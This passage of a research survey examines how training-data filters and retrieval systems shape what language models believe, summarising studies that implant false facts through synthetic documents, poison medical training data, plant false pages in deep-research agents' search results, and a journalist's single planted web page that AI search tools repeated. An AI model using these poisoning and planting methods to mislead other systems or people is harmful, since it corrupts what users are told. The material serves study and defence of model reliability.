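Most of the implanted claims passed all of these tests. The trained models used them in indirect tasks, defended them in debate and represented them internally much as they represented true statements. The absurd claims did less well. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. Whether this model believes the claim depends on the test, so a study with only one test can easily mislead.

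Putting the false claim in the model's prompt, without any training, produced similar answers at first, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this by training models to absorb facts from their prompts. This worked better than prompting alone, but the models still abandoned the beliefs under sustained pushback.

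The variety of the documents also mattered. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of one text, it did about as well on direct questions as a model trained on varied documents, but it used the claim much less in indirect tasks. Removing near-duplicates when cleaning data therefore removes copies, which seem to teach a model mostly to repeat a claim, but leaves the varied documents that teach it to reason from the claim.

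Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found an even larger gap between what models answer and what they do. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country, and trained matching models on true ones. They then used the models in a guessing game with a board of eight cities. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers.

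On direct questions, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, their answers led to the false capital on only 2.7% to 21.3% of boards. That was still 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true statements. Training on false statements also caused mistakes with no obvious connection to the false claim. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often, so most of its new errors involved other cities.

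These beliefs seem much shallower than the ones Slocum and colleagues implanted, probably because the training statements were short and repetitive and the models already knew the capital of France very well.

A correct direct answer can be just as misleading. Tian and Rizoiu took a model whose training had replaced true capitals with false ones and trained it further on the true ones. It then preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but scored 10.8% in the game, where random guessing would score 12.5%. A model that got the same corrective training but had never been trained on the false capitals scored 88.4%. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, which is closer to what a web crawl contains, the corrected model scored 82.7%.

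### What changes when developers remove documents

Experiments on filtering rarely use tests this thorough. Most measure how many questions a model answers correctly. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on differently filtered data. Their quality filter scored pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They also ran an inverse filter, which removed the pages with the best scores. The table shows how some of these filters changed performance on question-answering tests, compared with training on all of C4, the web dataset.

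| Text removed from C4 | All questions | Biomedical questions | Questions about books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-scoring 9% | +2.5% | +6.1% | −2.2% |
| Worst-scoring 54% | +0.7% | +1.7% | −6.7% |
| Best-scoring 27% | −3.1% | −2.2% | +2.1% |

The lightest filter helped most, which fits the finding by Nait Saada and colleagues that these filters work mainly by removing noise. Performance on questions about books fell under every version of the filter and rose under its inverse, although books were among the filter's own examples of good text. Longpre and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a single measure of quality. Because Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) each model on the relevant kind of question before testing it, the results show how well the models could learn to answer but give little evidence of what they believed.

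Removing a source may not remove its claims. When Longpre and colleagues left Wikipedia out of the Pile, a large training dataset, the model's performance on questions based on Wikipedia fell by only 1.3%, compared with 3.2% when they left out Common Crawl. Wikipedia made up about 2% of the dataset, and the rest of the web presumably repeats much of its content. Similarly, a developer who blocks the site where a rumour started may still be training on hundreds of pages that repeat it.

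Filtering out bad text can make a model worse at recognising it. Models trained without toxic text produced less of it, but they were worse at identifying insults and hate speech. If falsehoods work the same way, a model that has never seen a popular myth might be easier to fool with it. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose deliberately training models on false claims paired with corrections. These pairs made up 5% to 10% of their fine-tuning text, and the rest was truthful data. Scores on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, rose by 12 points. This seems to conflict with *Negation Neglect*, in which models came to believe claims that their training documents flagged as false. One difference may be that Raza and colleagues trained models directly to answer a false claim with its correction, while the models in *Negation Neglect*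 learned to predict whole documents that contained the claim.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes the experiment that best separates origin from accuracy. Researchers fine-tuned models to write short factual texts, using either Wikipedia articles or the models' own earlier answers as training data. They split these texts into single claims and filtered them. One filter kept claims that Wikipedia supported, and another kept claims that a probe of the model's internal activity classified as true. The researchers then asked each model about people, stories and medical terms that were not in the fine-tuning data, and compared its answers with Wikipedia. The results for Mistral 7B follow.

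| Fine-tuning text | Correct claims, biographies | Correct claims, plots | Correct claims, medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% |
| Wikipedia text, filtered by the probe | 66.9% | 64.8% | 64.1% |
| The model's own text, random claims | 53.4% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
| The model's own text, claims that Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
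| The model's own text, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

Origin alone had no consistent effect. Training on Wikipedia worked better than training on the model's own unfiltered text for medical terms, worse for plots and about the same for biographies. Filtering the claims helped in every case. Text filtered by the probe (last row) also gave better results than text checked against Wikipedia (the row above), even though it was less accurate. The researchers think training works best on claims that match what the model already knows, because training on unfamiliar facts may teach it to state things it does not know.

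Part of the improvement over the first row comes from caution. The original model made about 63 claims per biography and almost never declined to answer, while the fine-tuned versions made 10 to 13 and declined about 30% of the time. But the fine-tuned versions were similar to each other in both respects, so caution does not explain most of the differences among them. The experiment shows how fine-tuning affects a model's general accuracy, but not whether the model came to believe the particular claims in the text.

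### A small amount of medical misinformation

Alber and colleagues (2025) tested how much misinformation makes a medical model more dangerous. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the field, they put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a model's training data. In a dataset of a trillion tokens, that would be ten million tokens, or about 20,000 pages of 500 tokens each. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. Clinicians judged the harm without knowing which model had written each passage.

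The models' scores on standard benchmarks did not change, presumably because few of the questions concerned the altered claims. Tian and Rizoiu measured the problem directly with MMLU. A model trained on false capitals scored 4.39 points lower than the original model, but a model trained on true capitals lost nearly as much. The 0.31-point difference between the two was small enough to be chance, so the drop came from the extra training, and the falsehoods had almost no visible effect on the score.

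Alber and colleagues also tested a defence based on biomedical knowledge graphs, databases of linked facts such as which drugs treat which diseases. They used the graphs to screen the model's answers. The review reports that this caught 91.9% of the harmful ones (the recall) and that 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful (the precision). It gives the combined measure, F1, as 85.7%. The formula is

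F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 86.3% for these figures, so one of them is probably slightly off. Either way, the check missed about one harmful answer in twelve, and nearly a fifth of its warnings were false alarms.

Unlike a quality score, this check depends on what a text claims, not on who wrote it or how well. It can only be as good as the graph, though. Medicine has unusually thorough databases, but no equivalent exists for most of what people write about politics or local history.

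A check also has to test for the right claim. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, police in New South Wales reported that 183 people faced legal action, 24 of them over fires they had allegedly lit deliberately. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. When Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on such posts, 15 of its 36 answers about the fires included the claim that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the figure of 183, so a program that searched for that number would have missed the other eight.

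They then varied the number and the wording separately. When passages paired the correct figure of 24 with "arrests for arson", the model asserted arson arrests in 58.3% of its answers. It never did so when passages gave the inflated figure but described the legal charges accurately. The false claim came from the wording, so a fact-checker who corrected only the number would have left it in place.

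### Models that have read only old books

Several research groups have trained models only on text from before a certain date. These models nearly isolate the effect of training on authentic but outdated documents, because a book from 1905 can be authentic and still be wrong about physics, medicine and race.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model whose training text stops at the end of 1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces similar models for Polish and mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models from 2025 with cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946.

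In 1913 many astronomers thought that the Milky Way was the entire universe. A model trained only on their books has no evidence of other galaxies, and its training would not penalise it for repeating their view. Researchers could test this with the Ranke models. Astronomers had settled the question by 1946, so the model with the latest cut-off should give a different answer from the one with the earliest, although both learned from authentic text.

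That is still a prediction, because the published tests mostly measure whether the cut-off works. Luo and colleagues built a set of 2,344 historical events to check that their model had knowledge of the past and not of the future. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising events from different years were to their model. Nobody seems to have given these models the full set of belief tests (indirect questions, challenges and probes) on outdated science.

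A document's date is part of its provenance, and it can be wrong. A scanned book from 1890 may have a preface from 1960, so Luo and colleagues filtered their text extensively for signs of later origin. The extra training needed to turn a model trained on historical text into a chatbot could also bring in modern knowledge. To reduce this risk, Luo and colleagues limited the vocabulary of the training answers to words from historical documents. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* describes taking training answers from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopaedias, but also using a language model to judge the chatbot's answers, which might let some modern ideas through.

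The talkie team also released a model trained on modern text, with the same design and the same amount of training computation. Comparing the two models can show the overall effect of changing the training text, but it can't isolate the effect of false claims, because old and modern texts also differ in subject, style and scan quality.

Older training text is better for some purposes. Longpre and colleagues trained models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and found that performance dropped as the time gap between the training text and the test grew, whether the training text was older or newer than the test. The 2022 model did worse than older ones on tests from the Obama years. A claim such as "the president is Barack Obama" was true when people wrote it, so a model needs the document's date to interpret the claim correctly.

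### Keeping only human-written text

Some developers want to filter out text that AI systems wrote. The main argument for this is the risk of model collapse, the gradual loss of information when each generation of models learns from the output of the last.

Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease. A model trained on these documents learns to mention the disease at the same rate, then writes 1,000 new documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, the successor never learns of the disease and cannot pass it on. Facts that appear often are much more likely to survive this process than rare ones, so each generation of models is likely to cover a slightly narrower range of facts than the one before.

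The argument is strongest when AI-written text replaces the original documents. If developers keep the originals and add AI-written text, the rare disease stays in the training data, though it makes up a smaller share. The argument is also about losing information rather than learning falsehoods. A rare error is as likely to disappear as a rare truth, while a popular misconception survives along with other common claims.

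A filter that keeps only human-written text would let through some false documents and remove some accurate ones. It would have removed the false documents about cakes that Slocum and colleagues used, because a language model wrote them, but it would have kept the Facebook posts about arson. It would also keep every page of a library from 1913, including outdated claims. The accurate text it would remove includes the model-written claims in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, which produced better results than Wikipedia when used for fine-tuning. That experiment involved one round of fine-tuning, so it does not refute the worry about many generations of training.

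The filter is also hard to apply, because most text carries no reliable record of who or what wrote it. A developer could keep only pages saved before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but that would discard everything people have written since, including corrections of earlier mistakes. Many new pages also have mixed origins, as when a person writes a report and a language model tidies it up.

### How a mixed filter could mislead

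Real filters combine signs of origin, style and usefulness. Such a mixture could give a model false beliefs in three main ways, and the evidence for each is incomplete.

A well-written false page will probably pass a filter and then affect what a model believes. This is a fairly safe inference from experiments on each step. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their average quality score in all 26 subject areas they examined, and Slocum and colleagues showed that a model can come to believe the claims in false documents. Nobody appears to have followed a set of false pages through the entire process.

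Quality filters can discard text that is true but plain. Longpre and colleagues found that their quality classifier gave low scores to technical text, including medical papers, and concluded that such filters may remove a lot of useful specialist material. But their models did better on biomedical questions after filtering, so the idea that models lose true beliefs this way is still an inference. The risk is probably greatest for facts that appear on only a few plain pages.

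When Slocum and colleagues removed every name and institution from their false documents, the model believed the claims just as much. An anonymous page in the training set may therefore influence a model's beliefs as much as a signed one, so a filter that removes anonymous pages could change what the model learns. Belief did fall somewhat on some of the tests when the researchers replaced technical language with everyday words, but that rewriting also made the documents more generic.

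**Filtering removes corrections of errors that well-known outlets share.** Suppose 100 pages discuss an old medical myth. Thirty come from well-known outlets, and all of them repeat it. The other 70 are mostly blogs and forum posts; 20 repeat the myth and 50 correct it. A filter keeps 90% of the outlets' pages and 20% of the rest.

| | Pages that repeat the myth | Pages that correct it | Share that repeat it |
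|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After filtering | 31 | 10 | 76% |

The filter did not screen for the myth, but it turned an even split into a three-to-one majority. Such a shift could change a model's answers. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training existing models on mixtures of true and false claims. When false versions made up at least half of the mixture, more than 55% of the models' answers switched from correct to false, usually abruptly, while overall performance hardly changed.

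Training does little to correct such an error if it is consistent, as Krestnikov found with small models. In further tests with models of up to 3 billion parameters, the preference for correct solutions over random errors disappeared when the wrong answers followed a pattern the model could learn, although the correct solution was still more likely than the particular wrong answer that fit the pattern. The claim that real filters remove corrections in this way is an inference. Testing it would require counting how many pages on each side of a set of known myths a filter removes.

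### An experiment that would separate the causes

In ordinary web data, authentic documents are often better written, more widely copied and more accurate than forgeries. If a model trained on them gives better answers, nobody can tell which of these differences was responsible. An experiment could separate the effects of authenticity and accuracy by creating authentic documents and forgeries, with true and false versions of each, and keeping everything else the same.

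Researchers could start with 80 obscure, checkable facts, such as the year a village station opened, and write a plausible false version of each. Obscure facts are better than invented ones, because a claim about a fictional person is neither true nor false, and better than famous ones, which the model already knows. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to a false claim before training predicted well whether the model would come to believe it, so the true and false versions should be about equally probable to the model at the start.

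The researchers would then set up a publisher with its own signing key and randomly divide the facts into four groups. The publisher would issue and sign the documents in two groups, one with true claims and one with false claims. The documents in the other two groups would carry the publisher's name but not its signature. One language model would write all the documents in the same style, with the same number for each fact.

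Since the model receives only the words, authenticity can affect its beliefs only if a developer filters by signature or adds a label showing the result of the signature check. The table shows which claims the model should come to believe if it absorbs whatever it reads.

| Documents | No filter | Authentic documents only | True documents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic and true | Believes | Believes | Believes |
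| Authentic and false | Believes | Believes | Does not |
| Forged and true | Believes | Does not | Believes |
| Forged and false | Believes | Does not | Does not |

Departures from this table would be the interesting results. If the model absorbed true claims more readily than false ones without any filter, then truth would have some pull of its own, perhaps because true claims fit better with the rest of what the model knows. To measure this, let B be the share of test questions on which the model follows the documents, minus the share for a model that never saw them. The effect of truth is then

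The average difference in B between true and false items, with authentic and forged items weighted equally, is ½ × [(B for authentic and true − B for authentic and false) + (B for forged and true − B for forged and false)].

Swapping the roles of truth and authenticity in the experiment would measure the effect of authenticity. Another version would add labels such as "verified" and "unverified" and test whether the model uses them. A third could vary the style and the number of copies to measure how much each contributes. The test questions should include indirect tasks and challenges, because Tian and Rizoiu found that direct answers can wrongly suggest that a model holds a belief or that it lacks one.

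Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for 40,000 documents, so 10,000 documents for each of 80 facts would cost about $1,600. Training a model from scratch would be closer to how developers use filters. It costs more but need not be prohibitive. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) puts the cost of training GPT-1914, a 774-million-parameter model trained on old books, at $1,440. A model that small might not show the same effects as a large one.

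No published study appears to have run the full experiment, but several have run parts of it. Slocum and colleagues attributed false claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody, and the apparent credibility of the source made no real difference. But so many documents agreed that a small effect might have been hard to detect. Tian and Rizoiu compared true and false training text with equal repetition but did not vary the source. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* varied origin and accuracy but did not test belief in the training claims. The experiments with random tags varied the source, but used agreement with other documents in place of truth. None of these studies included a forged document that makes a true claim, so none can show what a model loses when a filter removes one.

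## How retrieval systems choose and weigh sources

The operator of a retrieval system can trace and remove a bad page, but no stage of an ordinary system checks a claim against independent evidence.

| Stage | What the system does | What this measures |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | Crawls pages and stores them | Whether the site admits the crawler and the page passes basic filters |
| Ranking | Scores stored passages against the question | Similarity in subject and wording, sometimes combined with the site's popularity or type |
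| Selection | Picks a few results to read or recommend | How well the titles, extracts and site names appeal to the model |
| Weighing | Writes an answer from passages that may conflict | Which version is more probable to the model, given all the text in its input |
| Citation | Attaches links to sentences | Which page appears to match each sentence |

Evidence of origin can enter at any of these stages and take the place of evidence of truth.

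### Indexing and ranking

An index can be biased before anyone searches it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) notes that Cloudflare, a company that routes over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers in July 2025 unless a site's owner allows them. Publishers who pay reporters have a reason to block crawlers, while propagandists want as many readers as possible, human or not. If the two groups act on these motives, blocking will remove accurate pages from the index more often than false ones.

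To rank what remains, many systems turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then multiply the lists together:

score = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ,

where the *q*s describe the question and the *p*s the passage. A high score means that the two texts are about the same thing. "Aspartame is safe" and "Aspartame is harmful" share a subject and most of their words, so either can score well for a question about the sweetener. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, encountered this problem with Google. They searched for statements on both sides of disputed questions, and the two searches returned many of the same pages.

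### What models found convincing in 2024

Wan and colleagues studied which web pages a model follows when the pages disagree. They collected contentious questions, such as whether electric cars are really green, along with paragraphs from real web pages that answered yes or no. The Llama 2 version of the dataset had 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs. They gave a model one paragraph from each side, in both orders, and told it to answer only from the text. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer.

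They then edited the paragraphs to see what changed the win rate. Adding scientific references or more information, or making the tone more objective, had no effect or lowered it slightly. Adding a first line stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although it gave the model no new evidence. For every model except GPT-4, a paragraph's similarity to the question also correlated strongly with its win rate.

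These models are now old, and the researchers had removed web addresses and dates from the text, so the models had little chance to judge a paragraph by its publisher. Experiments in 2026 restored the publishers' names.

### Choosing by name

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by showing them pairs of articles with the same meaning under different publishers' names and asking which was better. A model that judged only content would have chosen each publisher about half the time. Several models instead strongly preferred some publishers over others, and these models largely agreed with each other.

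Some of this behaviour was sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health but only 19% of the time when they were about computer vision, so they had evidently learned that a source can be good on one kind of question and not another. Other results were harder to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it appeared under its full name, but in only 53% when it appeared under its X handle. Models also tended to treat similar-looking names alike, which Khan and colleagues warn could help an impostor who picks a name close to a trusted one. Models told to ignore the source mostly failed to do so.

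*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that real differences in content often do not easily outweigh the preference models show between identical articles. In the study, 12 models acted as agents that searched the web for products, hotels and research papers in response to 4,822 requests. A separate model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing the name of the site. The researchers also rotated every list of results so that each item appeared once in each position.

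Among items that met the same requirements, every model favoured some sites over others. All 12 favoured Walmart, for example, but only two favoured Target. The table covers pairs in which one item met an extra requirement and the agent chose only one of the two. It gives the median share of these pairs in which the agent chose the worse item.

| Site of the worse item | Site of the better item | Worse item chosen |
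|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

Site names partly caused these preferences. Hiding names and addresses weakened them, and putting a preferred site's name on an item made every model more likely to select it in every domain.

An experienced shopper might also, quite reasonably, rely on what they know about a shop when a listing doesn't mention returns. Missing information seems to explain part of the agents' reliance on the source, because they relied on it less when Song and colleagues supplied that information. But the agents could also learn the habit from training that rewarded them for choosing the better item. If that item usually came from one site, they learned to prefer the site, much as the models in an earlier experiment learned to follow an annotation that was usually right. The experiment shows that a name can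 outweigh evidence the agent has already retrieved, although choosing a hotel is not the same as judging a claim.

### When passages conflict

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested disputes over facts. They wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting statements about fictional people, buildings and events, so that the models could not know the answer. They showed each pair to 13 downloadable models, first without sources and then with invented ones, and measured

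source preference = P(version A, with sources named) − P(version A, without sources).

If a model's probability for version A rises from 50% to 60% once A is attributed to a government agency and B to a social media user, its preference for the agency is 10 percentage points. Across the models, government agencies ranked first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

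Repetition could reverse this order. The researchers paired a government agency's statement with a conflicting one from social media, and gave the social media version extra support in three ways.

| Extra support for the social media version | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| A second copy, from a different user | 33.9 points |
| A second user's name added to the same copy | 6.2 points |
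| A second copy, from the same user | 30.0 points |

A second user's agreement is some evidence, provided that they did not copy the first. A reader who reasoned well would therefore treat the first two kinds of support alike and ignore the third. The models instead responded to how often the text appeared, and hardly at all to how many people were behind it. Schuster and colleagues also told the models to consider credibility and disregard simple repetition, which helped but in most cases did not fully restore the original order.

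The test covered only exact copies, which a retrieval system can delete before the model sees them, and not rewritten ones.

The effect of prestige is less consistent than the effect of repetition. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims combined with real and invented citations. The prestige of the cited journal made almost no difference, but the presence of a citation did. Adding an invented citation to a true claim raised the models' error rates by 3 to 22 percentage points, and adding a real one also raised error rates in six of the seven models.

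This seems to conflict with the idea that models defer to citations, since deferring to a citation for a true claim would have produced the right answer. One explanation is that many of the citations looked wrong. Half came from a different field than the claim, and the real citations attached to general-knowledge claims came from unrelated papers. A medical citation for a claim about a film might make a reader suspicious. On false claims, invented citations made three models more accurate and three others less accurate, so they seem to make some models more likely to reject a claim and others more likely to accept it.

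The effect of a source's authority also depends on the kind of claim. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) describes tests on four models in which more authoritative sources, up to the World Health Organization, moved the models towards accepting clearly false claims but moved all four away from accepting claims stated in absolute terms.

### One false document in a long search

Deep-research agents run many searches before writing a report, which should give them more chances to notice a false claim. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 research tasks in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*. For each task, they chose a false conclusion, confirmed by hand that it was false, and had a language model write documents supporting it. They then added these documents to the agents' search results. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. The table shows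 average failure rates for six combinations of agent software and model.

| What the researchers varied | Reports that endorsed the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Number of false documents: none, one, three, five | 0%, 54.7%, 61.0%, 58.3% |
| Authority of the supposed institution: high, medium, low | 61.0%, 57.7%, 46.2% |
| Style: research paper, blog, news article, social media post | 61.0%, 53.0%, 44.0%, 37.5% |
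| Place in the search results: front, spread out, back | 66.2%, 65.5%, 64.5% |
| Time of entry: before research, during it, just before writing | 40.5%, 44.2%, 85.5% |

A document's style mattered more than the institution named on it, and both are easy to fake. Adding more documents after the first had little further effect, whereas repetition had a strong effect in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues. This is probably because Schuster's models always received a competing version along with the repeated text. Many of the false conclusions in Zhu's tasks concerned a method or event that does not exist, and few web pages deny such things.

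The models could often have caught the error. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with access to search had all classified it as misleading, and three of those models were later used to run the agents. A model could therefore identify a document as false when asked to check it, but adopt its conclusion during a research task without that instruction. Adding an instruction to verify evidence and a second agent to review the report lowered the failure rate in one system from 60–76% to 15–62%, depending on the model. The second agent sometimes failed, possibly because it searched the same contaminated results.

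Google's Gemini Deep Research was more sensitive to authority. It endorsed the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the documents came from a high-authority institution and in 8% when they came from a low-authority one. The researchers supplied these documents to Gemini as files, which a system may give more weight to than pages it finds itself.

### The word "verified"

When a system labels a source as verified, a model may treat the source's claim as true. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and then added a note that, according to "the verified source", a particular wrong answer was correct. In seven of the models, the note reversed 45% to 88% of the answers that had been right without it. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no more wrong answers than before. In the five models on which they tried several wordings, the "verified"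 note always caused more errors than a hedged suggestion of the same answer.

Nobody had verified anything, and any web page can contain such a note. A more careful system could cause the same problem by accident. If it checked a press release's signature and passed the result to the model as "source verified", the statement would be accurate about the signature, but these results suggest that many models would treat it as support for everything in the release. "Signature valid; claims not checked" would describe the check accurately, though no one seems to have tested whether models respond to it properly.

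Developers train models not to agree with users who are wrong, but this training may not stop models from agreeing with sources that are wrong. Kumar and Chopra identified patterns in the models' internal activity that accompanied agreement with a source and others that accompanied agreement with a user. In three models, removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 65 to 80 percentage points and had much less effect on agreement with wrong users. Removing the user pattern mainly affected agreement with users. Removing the source pattern presumably also makes a model less willing to accept a correction from a source that is right.

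### What a citation can establish

A reader can ask whether the cited page exists, whether it supports the sentence, and whether the sentence is true. Each question needs a different check, and a citation can pass any one of them and fail another.

Following the link is enough to show whether a cited source exists. Models without web access often cite sources that don't exist, as Topaz and colleagues found with medical references. A system that links only to pages it has retrieved should rarely do this.

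To tell whether a cited page supports a statement, someone has to read the two together. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of answers to medical questions. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, its sources did not support about 30% of its individual statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

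For news, the largest audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. These figures include answers with no sources, so they overstate how often a cited page failed to support a claim.

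In one answer, Gemini attributed a statement about Elon Musk to Radio France, but the video it linked to was from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, and contained none of the information. The statement came from a comedy segment, and Gemini presented it as news. A correct link would have fixed only the first error, because the segment was authentic but the statement was not a factual claim.

Checking whether a claim is true requires evidence from outside the cited page. The journalists found significant accuracy problems, including altered quotations, in 20% of answers. A claim can be false even when its source supports it. The sentence about bixonimania in the Cureus article cited a real preprint that described the disease, but the disease was invented. A true claim can also lack support, as when an assistant correctly names a country's capital but links to a page that doesn't mention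 it.

The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since they compete with the assistants for readers. They also told the assistants to use the broadcasters' material where possible, which may have caused some of the sourcing errors. The answers date from May and June 2025. In the BBC's part of the study, 37% of answers had at least one significant problem, down from 51% in its earlier test. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

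Citations may not show how the model reached its answer, though readers often assume they do. Khurana and colleagues cite research by Dassen and others in which up to 57% of citations in retrieval systems were added afterwards, to fit an answer the model had already produced. Such a citation may support the sentence, but it is poor provenance because it does not show where the claim came from. Few readers will find out, because *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

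### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. By one estimate it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people visit the sites, so some researchers suspected that the network was publishing mainly for crawlers and search systems, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, reported that it had tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims chosen from those the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. Some of the prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for an article promoting it. The figure therefore measures how chatbots respond to a test designed around the network's claims, rather than how often an ordinary user will see Russian propaganda.

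*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a later academic test of four chatbots. Only 5% of their answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, sometimes to warn about them. These references appeared mostly when a question was about a narrow claim that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a lack of better pages, which they call a data void.

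The two tests used different questions, so the lower figure does not refute the higher one. They may both reflect the same mechanism. Suppose a system reads the five best-matching pages. A question about the war as a whole matches thousands of reputable pages, so a propaganda site will rarely be among the five. But a rumour about a particular village may match only four pages, all from the network. By publishing millions of articles, the network can cheaply become the only source on thousands of such narrow questions.

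The 2026 experiments support this account, though they did not test the network directly. Zhu and colleagues found that a single document was often enough when little else addressed the false conclusion. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could outweigh a more trusted source, so a large number of pages may help the network even where better pages exist.

The remedy depends on the cause. An operator can block the network's known domains, and this is one of the cases where a record of origin is most useful, because the sites deserve their bad reputation. But the network can register new domains, and other sites can copy its stories. Blocking also leaves the void in place, so either the system has to report that it found no reliable evidence, or reputable outlets have to cover rumours they would normally ignore.

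### One planted page

When little has been published on a subject, one person can supply the answer that AI search tools give. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI – and it only took 20 minutes* (2026), the BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes writing a page on a personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. The page ranked Germain first and cited a championship that does not exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI search tools were repeating the ranking to people who asked about the subject, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

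The page was authentic, so a valid signature would have made no difference. No better page outranked it because nobody else had written about the subject. The trick is harmless with hot dogs, but it could also work for a little-known supplement or a small company's safety record. Every statement about the championship led back to one page, written by the person who benefited from it, and that would have been a useful warning sign.

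### Weighting passages by credibility

An operator can estimate how reliable each source is and give its passages more or less influence. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest method has four steps:

1. Estimate each source's reliability *r* on this kind of question, from checked claims or by a truth-discovery method such as Google's Knowledge-Based Trust.
2. Have the model extract an answer from each passage separately.
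3. Give each answer a weight of ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)).
4. Add up the weights on each side and choose the larger total.

If the sources are independent, the reliability estimates are right and both answers were equally likely to begin with, no other way of combining the votes is more likely to pick the right answer. A source with a reliability of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, one with a reliability of 0.6 has a weight of 0.41, and one with a reliability of 0.5 has a weight of zero.

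Suppose a transport ministry with a reliability of 0.9 reports that a bridge is open, and local blogs with a reliability of 0.6 report that it is closed.

| Blogs that disagree with the ministry | Total weight against the ministry (its own is 2.20) | Probability that the bridge is open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 80% |
| 5 | 2.03 | 54% |
| 6 | 2.43 | 44% |

The system will give the ministry's answer even when as many as five blogs contradict it. This is usually right, but the ministry is wrong on a tenth of such questions, and on those the system will give the wrong answer even when up to five blogs have the correct one. Showing the probability with the answer would help, since a user who sees 54% knows to check before driving there. Blogs that copied the story from one another should count as a single source.

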